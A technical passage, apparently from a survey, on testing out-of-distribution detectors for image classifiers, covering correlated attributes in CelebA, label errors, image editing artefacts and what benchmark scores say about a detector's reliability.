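During training, the method takes a batch of images with the same gender label and randomly swaps the smiling parts of their feature vectors. A second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish the swapped vectors from the real ones, while the main network learns to make them indistinguishable. The method then repeats this with images that share a smiling label, swapping the gender parts.

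In a linear example, two attributes have a correlation of 0.8, and the model receives a noisy measurement of each. Without a penalty, the best estimate of the first attribute is 0.81 times its own measurement plus 0.14 times the other. Using the second measurement helps compensate for noise while the correlation lasts, but the variance explained drops from 91.9% on correlated data to 87.6% on uncorrelated data. With a penalty that enforces full independence, the model explains 69.8% on correlated data and 65.0% on uncorrelated data. With the conditional penalty, each estimate uses only its own measurement, and the model explains 90.9% on both kinds of data.

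Funke and colleagues then trained networks on CelebA faces with a correlation of 0.8 between Male and Smiling. The table shows the share of incorrect predictions for each combination.

| Training | Women, not smiling (common) | Men, smiling (common) | Women, smiling (rare) | Men, not smiling (rare) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 4% | 5% | 33% | 49% |
| Full independence | 24% | 28% | 11% | 26% |
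| Conditional independence | 9% | 9% | 19% | 25% |

If the four combinations were equally common, the average error would be 23% with no penalty, 22% with full independence and 15.5% with conditional independence. In the training proportions, where each common combination makes up 45% of the images and each rare one 5%, the errors would be about 8%, 25% and 10%. Compared with no penalty, the conditional penalty raises the error in the training proportions by about two points, and the rare combinations remain much harder than the common ones. Even with separate parts, correlated training data affected how well the network recognized each attribute.

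A detector could use such features to identify an image in which one part indicates a woman and the other glasses, although no training image showed both. Funke and colleagues didn't test detection, and the method would not help when the correlation is perfect. In that case, both parts could encode whether the person wears glasses. Each part would then be constant among images with the same label, so the two would be conditionally independent and the penalty would be zero. Training would not favor a solution that recognizes gender over this one.

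Information about an attribute can also come from a model trained on other data. *Language-Assisted Feature Transformation for Anomaly Detection* (Yun, Ha and colleagues, 2025) lets the user describe the attribute in words. For hair colour, the user supplies phrases for different colours, such as "a photo of a person with brown hair". CLIP turns each phrase into a vector, and the differences between the vectors give the directions in its feature space that correspond to hair colour. The method removes those directions from the image features to ignore hair colour, or keeps only those directions to react to hair colour alone. It then scores an image by its similarity to the nearest normal images.

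The method needs no labelled images or further training. But Yun and colleagues found that ignoring an attribute is generally harder than focusing on it. They typically used 32 to 384 directions to ignore an attribute and 8 to 32 to focus on one. The method also depends on CLIP having separate directions for the two attributes. If the directions for lipstick and gender overlap, removing one will weaken the other.

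### Saying what kind of shift occurred

An operator could also ask the detector to report what has changed, but a single score often can't provide that information. Detector 2 in the invented example gives damaged parts the same distribution of scores as sound parts in new lighting, so no calculation based on the score alone can distinguish them. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for nearly any single score, different distributions of images can produce identical distributions of scores. This is because when many different images share a score, some can become more common and others less common without changing how often that score occurs. The proof doesn't show that any particular pair of shifts, such as damage and lighting, will be indistinguishable.

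The paper's own detector, DISC, produces many numbers for each image. It uses a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images like those in the training set. DISC adds different amounts of noise to the test image, removes it, and compares the result with the original in several ways, including errors in individual pixels, differences in local structure and changes in texture. A digit and a partly blacked-out photograph might both be unusual, but for different reasons.

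Jaziri and colleagues used CIFAR-10 as the training data and five kinds of image as OOD data: handwritten digits, butterflies, mirrored photographs, photographs with a fifth of the pixels blacked out, and images with small changes designed to mislead a classifier. They measured the ordinary AUROC and how often a small network, trained on labelled examples, could identify the kind of image from the detector's output.

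| Input to the network | AUROC, CIFAR-10 | Kind named correctly, CIFAR-10 | Kind named correctly, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.826 | 37.6% | 20.2% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.842 | 49.6% | 19.0% |
| Ten detection scores together | not reported | 70.8% | 33.7% |
| DISC | 0.826 | 71.3% | 62.0% |

On CIFAR-10, DISC and maximum softmax probability had the same AUROC, but DISC was nearly twice as good at identifying the kind of shift. Most of this advantage seems to come from using several numbers instead of one, because ten ordinary scores together did about as well. On ImageNet, with a different set of OOD images, the measurements from the diffusion model added much more. The kinds of image in these tests differ far more than a man without glasses differs from a woman with them. The user must also already have labelled examples of each kind.

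A detector based on rules can identify an odd combination without such examples. Kirchheim and Ortmeier (2025), in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection with Markov Logic Networks*, train a separate network for each attribute and check the results against weighted rules. For traffic signs, one rule requires a stop sign to be red and octagonal. If $\varphi_i(x)$ is 1 when image $x$ satisfies rule $i$ and 0 otherwise, and $w_i$ is the weight of the rule, the score is

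$$s(x)=-\sum_iw_i\,\varphi_i(x)$$

Breaking a rule raises the score by the rule's weight, so the user can see which rule contributed. A stop sign with the wrong shape, for example, adds about 4.89. The weights come from the training data, and a rule with many exceptions can have a small or even negative weight.

For CelebA, a search through 702 candidate rules selected five:

- The person is young.
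- A person with heavy makeup has grey hair.
- A person with lipstick has grey hair.
- A person with lipstick has no beard.
- A person who isn't male has no beard.

The rules about grey hair look wrong as descriptions of people, but the search kept rules that improved detection of a set of texture images, and a rule that is usually false can still help if it has a negative weight. Kirchheim and Ortmeier also warn that a rule such as the one about beards could bias the detector against a minority. Because the rules are explicit, an operator can at least find and remove such a rule.

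The rules alone reached an AUROC of 0.841 on CelebA, and the Mahalanobis distance alone reached 0.951. Combining them gave 0.960 and reduced the FPR95 from 17.8% to 14.2%. A version that treated every rule as strict scored only 0.511. The OOD images were scenes, natural photographs and random noise, so these results don't show how well the rules detect a new combination of facial attributes.

A rule that connects gender with glasses should flag a woman with glasses if the two attribute networks recognize gender and glasses separately. If both networks learned from a set in which the attributes always matched, they would probably learn the same cue, and the rule would not flag her. In the traffic-sign tests, when the networks for class, colour and shape shared all their layers except the last, their errors became more closely linked, and the AUROC of the rules alone fell from 0.862 to 0.536.

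### Changing an attribute by degrees

Changing an attribute gradually shows how large a shift must be before a detector reacts. It also avoids having to decide when an image becomes OOD. Park, Hong and colleagues (2021) built three tests of this kind in *Natural Attribute-based Shift Detection*. In the first, they train a gender classifier on 1,282 photographs of 26-year-olds and then give it faces of younger people, down to age one. In the second, they train a classifier to tell whether book reviews from 2005 are positive or negative and then give it reviews from later years. In the third, a classifier predicts gender from hand X-rays, whose brightness they multiply by factors from 0 to 4.5. The table gives the AUROC at two steps in each series.

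| Test data | Maximum softmax probability | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| Faces aged 15 to 16 | 0.694 | 0.599 |
| Faces aged 1 | 0.807 | 0.512 |
| Reviews from 2010 | 0.481 | 0.540 |
| Reviews from 2014 | 0.389 | 0.768 |
| X-rays at 0.6 times normal brightness | 0.523 | 0.645 |
| X-rays at 4.5 times normal brightness | 0.851 | 0.982 |

For faces aged 21 to 25, none of the five scores tested on the ordinary classifier exceeded 0.54. At larger shifts, the score that worked depended on where the features moved. The features of children's faces moved between those of men and women, where the classifier was less confident. They remained close to the training data, so the Mahalanobis distance missed them. Later reviews moved away from both the training data and the boundary between the classes, so the distance grew while the classifier became more confident. Very bright X-rays moved away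 from the training data but stayed near the boundary, and both the confidence score and the Mahalanobis distance detected them.

Park, Hong and colleagues changed the training to push the class averages further apart and to make the network use more of its feature dimensions. For one-year-olds, this raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance from 0.512 to 0.903, while gender accuracy on 26-year-olds fell only from 94.6% to 94.1%. The results for late reviews and very bright X-rays barely changed.

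Whether that is an improvement depends on what the detector is for, because a user might want it to ignore age. Testing whether a detector reacts to one attribute and ignores another requires two graded series, one for each attribute. The score should rise as the relevant attribute changes and stay flat as the irrelevant one changes. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to image content and style. Its benchmark, IS-OOD, sorts 11.6 million images from ImageNet-21K, a larger version of ImageNet, by how much they differ from the usual thousand-class version. It has eight levels each for content and style, which gives 64 groups.

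To measure the two differences separately, they split CLIP's features into a content half, which should stay the same when only the style changes, and a style half, which should stay the same when only the object changes. They learned the split from text, because it is easy to write a phrase that pairs any object with any style, such as a sketch. The split works fairly well. Classification accuracy on ImageNet was 67.5% with the content half alone, compared with 70.1% with all the features. Accuracy with the style half alone was only 7.3%, but that is well above the 0.1% expected from guessing, so the style half still carries some information about content.

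Long and colleagues then fitted a straight line to each detector's AUROC across the eight levels. The table gives the slopes in hundredths of AUROC per level, for ImageNet-21K and for a second set of images, which they generated.

| Score | Content, ImageNet-21K | Style, ImageNet-21K | Content, generated | Style, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 5.59 | −1.95 | 2.33 | 0.23 |
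| ODIN | 5.26 | −0.46 | 2.71 | 0.72 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 3.50 | −1.98 | 2.71 | 2.91 |
| Nearest neighbours | 6.64 | −2.18 | 3.30 | 1.71 |

On ImageNet-21K, all four scores react mainly to content, and an unusual style makes new content slightly harder to detect. The generated images include much stronger styles, such as paper cut-outs and stained glass, which make detection easier. On these images, the Mahalanobis distance reacts slightly more to style than to content, so a user who wants to ignore style would get false alarms they wouldn't expect from the ImageNet-21K results.

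Most of the original images with unusual content also have an unusual style, and the published counts for the 64 groups give a correlation of 0.63 between content level and style level. No image has the lowest content level and the highest style level, and only 898 have the reverse. Long and colleagues leave out groups with too few images, so the average for a high content level includes more images in unusual styles than the average for a low one. A detector that reacted only to style could therefore appear to react to content.

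Long and colleagues made the generated set partly to remove this correlation. It pairs object names from ImageNet-21K with 51 styles and has 5,000 images in every group. However, most detectors did better at the generated set's lowest content levels than on ImageNet-21K. They suspect that the detectors were reacting to patterns that the image generator leaves in every picture, whatever its content or style.

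## Do the images differ only in the named attributes?

A detector that reacts to an image generator's traces is using a difference that nobody meant to put into the test. Let $u$ stand for everything in an image apart from the label attribute L and the correlate C, such as the hair, the lighting and the sharpness. Every benchmark with correlated attributes assumes that

$$p(u\mid L,C)=p(u)$$

The test assumes that moving from one cell to another changes the named attribute and nothing else that a detector could use. Wiles and colleagues make the weaker assumption that each cell looks the same in training and in testing. Drawing the training and test images from one collection satisfies the weaker assumption, but doesn't ensure that men with and without glasses are alike in every other respect. The designer also sorts the images by their labels, so a wrong label puts an image in the wrong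 cell.

### Wrong labels in CelebA

Lingenfelter and colleagues (2022), in *A Quantitative Analysis of Labeling Issues in the CelebA Dataset*, estimated that at least a third of the images have one or more wrong labels. *Identifying Incorrect Annotations in Multi-Label Classification Data* (2022) puts the share at about 15%, or some 30,000 images. These figures overstate the problem for a test with two attributes, because they include images with an error in any of their 40 labels. If every label had an independent 1% chance of being wrong, about a third of the images would contain an error ($1-0.99^{40}\approx0.33$).

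A designer needs to know how often each attribute is mislabelled. In *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values* (Wu, Bezold and colleagues, 2022), two people independently labelled 1,000 images. The researchers then checked CelebA's own labels for the 12 attributes on which the two people agreed at least 95% of the time, using at least 500 images for each label value.

| Attribute | Disagreements per 1,000 images | Wrong among "yes" labels | Wrong among "no" labels |
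|---|---|---|---|
| Eyeglasses | 3 | 3.0% | 0.4% |
| Wearing Hat | 14 | 5.8% | 1.1% |
| Mouth Slightly Open | 17 | 1.6% | 20.9% |
| Bald | 18 | 43.4% | 0.4% |
| Male | 23 | 4.2% | 0.2% |
| Wearing Necktie | 27 | 30.0% | 1.0% |
| No Beard | 34 | 1.2% | 39.2% |
| Gray Hair | 37 | 17.0% | 3.8% |
| Attractive | 377 | not checked | not checked |

The paper's abstract reverses the two rates for open mouths. Some published attribute pairs, such as beards with hats and smiles with neckties, use the least accurate labels. Of the faces that CelebA labels as bearded, 39% had no beard, and of those it labels as wearing a necktie, 30% had no visible necktie. Cropping may explain the missing neckties, if the labelling company saw whole photographs and the auditors saw only the face.

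### Eyeglasses, gender and attractiveness

Eyeglasses are a visible object. In all three disagreements, the person had pushed their glasses up onto their head. A one-line definition would have settled the disagreements.

The Male label is an annotator's judgment of a face, and it is very consistent. Among 5,068 pairs of duplicate photographs in CelebA, Wu, Bezold and colleagues found only 12 with different Male labels. But two annotators who both judge by hair and makeup will agree with each other whatever the person's gender is. Denton, Hutchinson and colleagues object in *Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias* (2019) that the label treats gender as binary and as obvious from appearance, and that celebrity photographs show a narrow range of gender expression. They decided not to edit faces along this attribute because doing so would only change a set of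 features that people commonly read as signs of gender.

So the label can stand for "an annotator would call this face male", but not for how the person identifies. Unlike "eyeglasses", it doesn't name one specific visible property. In a benchmark, "woman with glasses" means a face with glasses that someone read as female from cues the designer hasn't listed.

Attractiveness is a matter of taste, so its labels can't be checked against a correct answer. The two annotators disagreed on 377 of 1,000 images, compared with about 500 expected from random labels. In Lu and Zhong's *Can Vision-Language Models Replace Human Annotators* (2024), a vision-language model agreed with CelebA on 986 of 1,000 images for Male, 970 for Eyeglasses and only 591 for Attractive. CelebA's own labels are more consistent, differing in only 9.5% of the duplicate pairs. They seem to reflect a fairly stable taste that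 other people don't share. A classifier can learn that taste, but whether an image breaks the correlation between attractiveness and hats depends on who judges the attractiveness.

### How wrong labels lower the AUROC

Suppose that a share $a$ of the images in the ID test set really belong in the OOD set, and a share $b$ of the OOD set really belong in the ID set. A perfect detector scores every true OOD image above every true ID image. Take a random image from each set. With probability $(1-a)(1-b)$ both are where they belong, and the detector ranks them correctly. With probability $ab$ both are in the wrong set, and the ranking counts as wrong. In the remaining pairs the two images are of the same kind, and the detector gets half a point on average. Therefore

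$$\text{AUROC}=(1-a)(1-b)+\tfrac12\bigl[a(1-b)+b(1-a)\bigr]=1-\frac{a+b}{2}$$

If 5% of each set belongs in the other, a perfect detector gets an AUROC of 0.95. More generally, if fractions $a$ and $b$ of the two sets belong in the other, a detector whose AUROC on clean sets would be $A$ gets $\tfrac12+(1-a-b)(A-\tfrac12)$. Wrong labels therefore move every result towards 0.5. With 5% wrong in each set, 0.80 becomes 0.77.

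Contamination can affect FPR95 much more. With 5% contamination in each set, the perfect detector still has an FPR95 of 5%. With 10%, a threshold that accepts 95% of the ID set has to accept half of the true OOD images in it. It then also accepts half of the true OOD images in the OOD set, which raises the FPR95 to 55%.

For attractiveness, the formula gives a ceiling between 0.62 and 0.95. The higher figure applies if the labels in CelebA flip at random, in which case a 9.5% difference between duplicates means that about 5% of them are wrong. The lower figure applies if the detector's classifications match the labels of one of the two annotators and the other labelled the test, which would put 37.7% of the images in the wrong set. The near-chance results of Madras and colleagues with Attractive are therefore weaker evidence against the detectors than they appear.

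Mislabelled images make up the largest share of rare cells, because they come from much larger cells. At the audited error rate of 3.0%, about 396 of the 13,193 images labelled Eyeglasses show no glasses. If annotators were equally likely to make this mistake for men and women, about 241 of the 396 would show women, because women are 61% of the people without glasses. These 241 images make up 9% of the cell for women with glasses, while the other 155 make up only 1.5% of the cell for men with glasses. The same reasoning gives these estimates for all four error rates.

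| Cell, by label | Test set | Images in the cell | Share that belongs in the other set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men with glasses | ID | 10,478 | 2.3% |
| Women without glasses | ID | 115,450 | 0.3% |
| Men without glasses | OOD | 73,956 | 5.6% |
| Women with glasses | OOD | 2,715 | 9.8% |

With balanced cells, a perfect detector would score about 0.955. The estimates are rough because the audit found only one wrong label among 563 images marked as not male and four among 925 marked as without glasses. By these estimates, a training set filtered for perfect correlation contains about 590 images of the combinations it is supposed to exclude.

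The bald men in the hair-colour tests seem to be a much worse case. If the 43.4% who are mislabelled looked just like random ID images, no detector could exceed 0.783, yet Ming and colleagues report 0.831 for the Mahalanobis distance. The mislabelled men must therefore differ from typical ID images, if only because they are all men. Many of the mislabelled men may also have thin or very short hair, since Wu, Bezold and colleagues suspect that the definition of baldness is ambiguous.

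Checking the test set by hand would remove most of this problem. A balanced test of gender and glasses has only 1,000 images, and a model can flag the labels most likely to be wrong. In Lu and Zhong's sample, the model flagged 30 of the 1,000 Eyeglasses labels, and reviewers agreed with it on two.

### Lipstick, hair and age

Even when the labels are correct, the cells still differ in other ways. In *Attention IoU*, Serianni, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers for all 40 attributes on a CelebA subset of 30,000 images and measured how strongly the predictions for each attribute correlate with those for Male. The absolute correlation was 0.88 for lipstick, 0.51 for moustaches, 0.37 for wavy hair, 0.34 for blond hair and 0.26 for eyeglasses. The correlations between labels in the full collection are weaker, at 0.79 for lipstick and 0.20 for eyeglasses (the latter calculated from the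 cell counts). CelebA has no label for hair length.

Balanced cells protect against a detector that uses only hair length, just as they protect against one that uses only gender, as long as hair length doesn't also vary with glasses.

Balancing doesn't help when a detector combines a feature such as lipstick with the glasses. About 48% of the duplicate photographs have the lipstick label, and 99% of the people with lipstick in CelebA are women, so roughly 82% of the women and 1% of the men in the whole collection have it. A detector could ignore gender and flag a face if it has both lipstick and glasses, or neither. If lipstick is equally common with and without glasses, this detector flags about 90% of the OOD images and 10% of the ID images, for an AUROC of about 0.90. But it accepts every woman with glasses and no lipstick, and flags every woman with neither, although the training set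 contains thousands of such women. Its AUROC on women without lipstick is therefore zero. Reporting results separately for faces with and without lipstick would reveal this, and CelebA should have nearly 500 women with glasses and no lipstick to test on.

Glasses also hide part of the evidence for gender. Serianni and colleagues mapped the parts of a face their Male classifiers relied on, mainly the eyes, eyebrows and mouth. Classifiers trained only on faces with glasses relied mostly on the mouth. Adding glasses to a face therefore also makes its gender harder to recognize, which may affect a confidence score.

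Adjusting the correlation between two attributes in the training set may not remove a link between them that runs through an unlabelled factor. Serianni and colleagues varied the correlation between Male and two hair attributes from −0.5 to −0.1. As the correlation weakened, the overlap between the image regions used for wavy hair and for Male shrank. The overlap for blond hair didn't change, which suggests that a hidden factor is correlated with both blond hair and Male. Blond hair is the label in several of the tests with bald people, where the designers set r by counting labels.

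Real photographs grouped by background can also differ in other ways. The CounterAnimals benchmark has an easy and a hard set of animal photographs, and the hard set is meant to show unusual surroundings. In *Concept Regions Matter*, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) found that the sets also differ in pose, scale and viewpoint. Flamingos, for instance, stand differently in the two sets. CLIP misclassified 32.1% of the easy images and 46.6% of the hard ones. After analyzing the image regions CLIP used, the researchers attributed only 6.2% of the errors on easy images and 7.3% of those on hard images to the background. In most of the errors, CLIP confused similar animals.

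### A detector of blur

Processing can also add a difference unrelated to what the images show. Heng and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with a Single Unconditional Diffusion Model*, tested a detector whose network takes images of 64 × 64 pixels. Enlarging the 32 × 32 CIFAR-10 images to that size blurred them, while shrinking the larger CelebA images left them sharp. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data and CelebA as OOD, the AUROC was 0.999. When the researchers first shrank the CelebA images to 32 × 32 and then enlarged both sets, the AUROC fell to 0.502.

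The detector had been separating blurry images from sharp ones. Its AUROC for CIFAR-10 against textures fell from 0.999 to 0.841 after the same correction, while its AUROCs for datasets of equal resolution didn't change. In *The Signal in the Noise*, Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026) cite the drop from 0.999 to 0.502 as their reason for shrinking the higher-resolution dataset in their own tests. They describe the drop as the difference between enlarging one dataset and shrinking the other, but Heng and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 both times.

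A test that uses only CelebA images avoids this mistake, but the photographs still vary in quality. CelebA's Blurry label would be of little help in balancing sharpness across the cells, because it was the least consistent of the 40 labels on duplicate photographs.

### Composites and rendered images

Composites remove some of the links between an object's appearance and its background that are found in photographs. For example, a duck's legs are usually visible when it is photographed on land but not on water. In Waterbirds, the designer picks the background after cutting out the bird, so the pose can't depend on it. The cut-out also records exactly which pixels belong to the bird, and Serianni and colleagues used this to check which parts of the image classifiers use. As the share of birds on matching backgrounds rose from 50% to 100%, accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background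 fell from 81% to 21%, and a score for how well the regions used by the classifier matched the bird fell from 0.72 to 0.42.

Pasting can leave hard edges and mismatched lighting. If every image in the test is a composite, these traces occur in all four cells and matter little. In the test with empty landscapes, however, every ID image has a pasted bird and the landscapes have nothing pasted on them, so a detector could reject a landscape because it lacks the edges rather than because it lacks a bird. This may partly explain why the nearest-neighbour detector accepted only 4.8% of the landscapes in the tests of Zohrabi and colleagues. Pasting a bird-shaped piece of other scenery onto each landscape would be a simple control.

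Rendering gives exact control over every factor, but changing a named attribute doesn't always change the image. Suppose the ID images in a dSprites test are squares rotated by less than a half-turn and hearts rotated by more, and the OOD images swap the two ranges. A square looks the same after a half-turn, so the OOD squares are practically identical to the ID squares. If squares make up half of each set, a quarter of the pairs behind the AUROC compare an OOD square with an ID square, and a detector can do no better than chance on those. Even if it ranks every other pair correctly, its AUROC can't exceed 0.875.

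The larger drawback is a lack of realism. In *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?*, Jung, Yu and colleagues (2026) considered an earlier set of fully synthetic faces insufficient for judging classifiers of photographs because they differ from real faces. Rendering is also of little use for changing gender or glasses. The common 3D face models produce stable edits but can change only pose and expression, according to *A Large-scale Evaluation of Text-guided Models for Facial Editing* (Nair, Pandit and Kerner, 2026).

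### Edited photographs

Editing a real photograph can give a realistic image and control over its attributes, but editors learn the correlations in their training data, so changing one attribute can change others. In the comparison in *AttDiff-GAN* (2026), three face editors added eyeglasses when asked to make a person look older, and two changed the person's apparent gender when asked to remove a smile. Nair and colleagues tested six editors that follow written instructions. In sequences of four edits, the editors made about 25 unrequested changes per 100 instructions. The count covers eight properties, including hair colour, beards, hats and glasses, but not makeup or skin. Nearly all the editors made more unrequested changes to dark-skinned men and to older people. In a test that involves gender, the traces left by editing could therefore differ between the cells.

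The combinations that a designer most needs may be the hardest to make. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) describes attempts to add beards to women in CelebA. One method pasted on hair with visible flaws, and the paper's own method did not make the edit. When used to change the Male attribute, the paper's method removed the makeup but kept the hair length, because CelebA includes men with long hair.

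Human checking helps, but it can mean discarding most of the images. Jung and colleagues edited 720 CelebA photographs to change the visible signs of sex and kept only the 230 that at least three of five annotators accepted. A second group of annotators judged that about 96% of these showed the intended change, and that hair colour and smiles were unchanged in the same proportion. The researchers had to allow changes in makeup, because their editing tool tended to remove it along with feminine features.

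Even a perfect edit tests something different from a comparison of real groups. An edit that changes only the signs of sex turns a woman with long hair into a man with long hair, and a detector might flag the new image only because such men are rare in CelebA. Jung and colleagues found that the two tests can also disagree for classifiers of blond hair. One training method cut the share of edited pairs with different predictions from 10.3% to 2.5%, but the largest difference in prediction rates between real men and women with the same hair colour rose from 47 to 51 percentage points. They suggest that the classifier used features such as hair length, which differ between real men and women but aren't changed by the edits.

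In *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (2026), the average difference between versions of the same photograph was 0.141 inside the face and 0.022 outside it. The edits therefore mostly stayed within the face, but they may also have changed other features there besides the intended ones. Agarwal and colleagues used an image editor to put objects from 33 classes into 20 kinds of background. CLIP's accuracy was an average of 24 points lower on the edited images than on the unedited originals, so the editing itself may have caused part of the drop.

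When the attributes are gender and glasses, a designer can edit only the glasses. Most of the editors that Nair and colleagues tested were good at adding or changing accessories. From each real photograph of a man or woman, the editor would produce one version with glasses and one without. Both versions carry the editor's traces and show the same hair, makeup, age and clothes. The designer would then measure how often the OOD version of a person gets the higher score. The OOD version is the one with glasses for women and the one without for men, so a detector that reacts only to glasses is right for all the women and wrong for all the men. The imaginary lipstick detector would still do well, so the designer would also have to report results separately for women without lipstick.

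## From a benchmark score to a claim about reliability

Suppose a designer has checked the labels, balanced the cells and edited only the glasses. A benchmark built this way could serve as evidence for three claims, listed here from weakest to strongest:

1. This detector fails on this pair of attributes.
2. Detectors of this kind fail when attributes are correlated.
3. Users can rely on this detector.

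To show that a detector fails on one pair, a tester needs only enough images to rule out chance and a statement of what the detector should have flagged. If the claim is about a formula such as maximum softmax probability (MSP) rather than one trained network, the tester also has to retrain the classifier several times. Madras and colleagues trained one network per pair, so their AUROCs describe four particular networks and also have some sampling error.

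A claim about a whole kind of detector requires tests of several detectors on several pairs, with a control that uses the same test images but uncorrelated training data. The evidence from Ming and colleagues and from Zhang and Ranganath supports only the narrower claim that output-based scores tend to get worse at detecting new classes on familiar backgrounds as the correlation grows. The Gram score missed only 4.3% of the new digits at the strongest correlation, so it would be too strong to say that detectors fail in general.

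The most direct evidence that users can rely on a detector is a labelled sample of the images they actually receive, scored with a threshold they fixed beforehand. For a user to be 95% confident that the detector misses fewer than 5% of OOD images, it would have to flag all 59 in a sample of 59 OOD images, because a detector that missed 5% would do so with probability $0.95^{59}\approx0.048$. If 1% of inputs are OOD, finding 59 of them means labelling about 5,900 inputs.

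### One failure and one success

A general claim of reliability might be that MSP flags new classes whatever their background. One clear exception refutes it. At the strongest correlation in ColorMNIST, MSP accepted 43% of the new digits. The designer chose the colours, and a 7 is neither a 0 nor a 1, so there are few other explanations for the failure. The result counts against the claim even though nobody needs to classify red digits, because the claim covers every background.

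The same result on coloured digits is not evidence against a narrow claim, such as a company's promise to detect unusual faces at one airport gate.

A detector's success on a test is evidence only about the shift in that test. The loss variant of local ensembles had the best result for the attributes Male and Eyeglasses, but it did worse than chance when Attractive replaced Male.

Inferring reliability from a good score requires four premises: the pair is representative, the test images resemble those in use, the threshold carries over, and the result holds after retraining.

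### Four of 780 pairs

CelebA's 40 attributes form 40 × 39 / 2 = 780 pairs, of which Madras and colleagues tested four. A designer can match each pair in two ways, for example by putting the glasses on the men or on the women, which makes 1,560 possible tests. Many would have too few images for some combinations of attributes.

A detector that passes on four randomly chosen pairs might still fail on about half of the others. A detector that fails on 53% of all pairs has a 5% chance of passing on four random ones ($0.47^4\approx0.05$). To rule out a failure rate above 5% at the same confidence level, a detector would have to pass on nearly 60 random pairs in a row. The researchers chose the four pairs because they wanted labels that are hard to predict and correlates that are small and local, so the pairs aren't a random sample.

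If a detector works because it measures what the training data leave undetermined, success on one pair of attributes is a reason to expect success on others, so a detector that works for glasses should also work for hats. This is a good argument when the theory behind the detector holds for the trained network. For local ensembles, the theory evidently didn't hold well enough, because the same formula worked with one label and failed with another.

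### Images in the test and images in use

A shop's camera might take small, dim pictures from above, while CelebA consists of celebrity photographs. In *SABRE*, Wisell and Sekeh (2026) measured how much a change of subject matter can affect a detection score. They applied nine scores to the same frozen version of CLIP. In one set of tests, the ID images were photographs from 100 ImageNet classes. In another, the ID images were microscope images of five types of colorectal tissue, and the OOD images showed other tissue types. The table gives the AUROC for four of the scores. Maximum concept matching (MCM) compares an image with the names of the known classes.

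| Score | ImageNet photographs against wildlife photographs | Known against new tissue types |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.879 | 0.299 |
| Energy | 0.985 | 0.436 |
| MCM | 0.977 | 0.312 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.931 | 0.796 |

The three scores that depend on the class names did worse than chance on tissue. Of the four scores, energy did best on photographs and the Mahalanobis distance did best on tissue.

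This experiment shows that a ranking of formulas from one field is a poor guide to another. Because it changes the ID images as well as the OOD images, it doesn't show that a detector will fail if users apply it to the same kind of ID images as in the test. To address the ranking problem, Wisell and Sekeh measure each score's AUROC on a small labelled sample from the new field and give no weight to scores with an AUROC of 0.5 or below. With 50 labelled images, this ruled out four of the nine scores on the tissue data. But the sample has to include OOD images, which many users don't have.

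The ranking of detection scores can also change within a field. In *Practical Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods for Image Classification*, Techapanurak and Okatani (2021) found that the Mahalanobis distance was among the better scores when the OOD images were irrelevant, such as cars shown to a classifier of dog breeds. But when a network trained on 46 kinds of food had to detect other kinds of food, the Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of only 0.619, compared with 0.846 for MSP.

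### Thresholds and other settings

A threshold that accepts 95% of ID test images may accept fewer in use. Suppose the scores of ID images follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. If a new camera raises every score by 0.5, the share of ID images that the detector flags as OOD rises from 5% to 12.6%. The AUROC doesn't change, because ID and OOD scores rise by the same amount.

*OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) reports a related problem in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error. Some detectors separated normal from anomalous scores well, but their scores were slow to cross the threshold set for use. *OOD-RL-Bench* recommends deciding in advance whether ranking, false alarms or delay matters most.

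Some detectors also have settings that researchers fit to OOD images. Researchers usually test the fitted detector on other images from the same OOD dataset. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, compared this with a stricter check, fitting the detector to several OOD datasets and testing it on a dataset not used in the fitting. The table gives the average AUROC.

| What the researchers fitted | CIFAR-100, familiar OOD dataset | CIFAR-100, new OOD dataset | ImageNet, familiar OOD dataset | ImageNet, new OOD dataset |
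|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.808 | 0.808 | 0.891 | 0.891 |
| Weights for 13 summary measurements | 0.852 | 0.804 | 0.921 | 0.902 |
| Weights for the whole feature vector | 0.945 | 0.747 | 0.989 | 0.917 |

On CIFAR-100, the detector with the highest AUROC in the usual test did worse on a new dataset than a score that required no fitting. The detector had largely learned to recognize particular datasets. Tuning a single constant on a separate validation dataset did not cause this problem.

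Li and colleagues found a similar pattern when they selected features for the Mahalanobis distance. Keeping only the directions most useful for detecting a given OOD dataset raised AUROC on that dataset by more than 10 points on average, but directions selected for one dataset worsened detection of others.

For tests with attributes, holding out whole pairs of attributes would be a stricter check. A detector tuned on some women with glasses and tested on others might have learned only what women with glasses look like, rather than anything about new combinations in general. The choice between the two variants of local ensembles is also a setting of this kind.

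### Retraining the classifier

Users often replace a classifier with a more accurate one and keep the detection formula. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 ResNet-50 networks, all trained on ImageNet but with different methods. It used eight OOD datasets, sorted into four categories by how far they were from ImageNet.

The category of OOD images accounted for 34% of the variance in AUROC. The interaction between detector and network accounted for another 21%, much more than either did alone, so a detector that is good with one network can be mediocre with another. Several detectors did best or nearly best on the network with the original training method, which suggests that their designers developed them on such networks.

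Higher accuracy did not guarantee better detection. Among networks less accurate than the original, which classified 76.2% of images correctly, detection tended to improve with accuracy (rank correlation 0.38). Among more accurate networks, detection tended to decline slightly as accuracy increased (−0.08).

These networks differ more than two runs of the same training program would, so the results overstate the risk of routine retraining. Some risk remains, though, since Zhang and Ranganath found large differences between Waterbirds datasets that differed only in the random seed.

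### When one flag in twenty is right

Even if all four premises hold, the usefulness of a flag depends on how common OOD images are, which neither AUROC nor FPR95 reflects.

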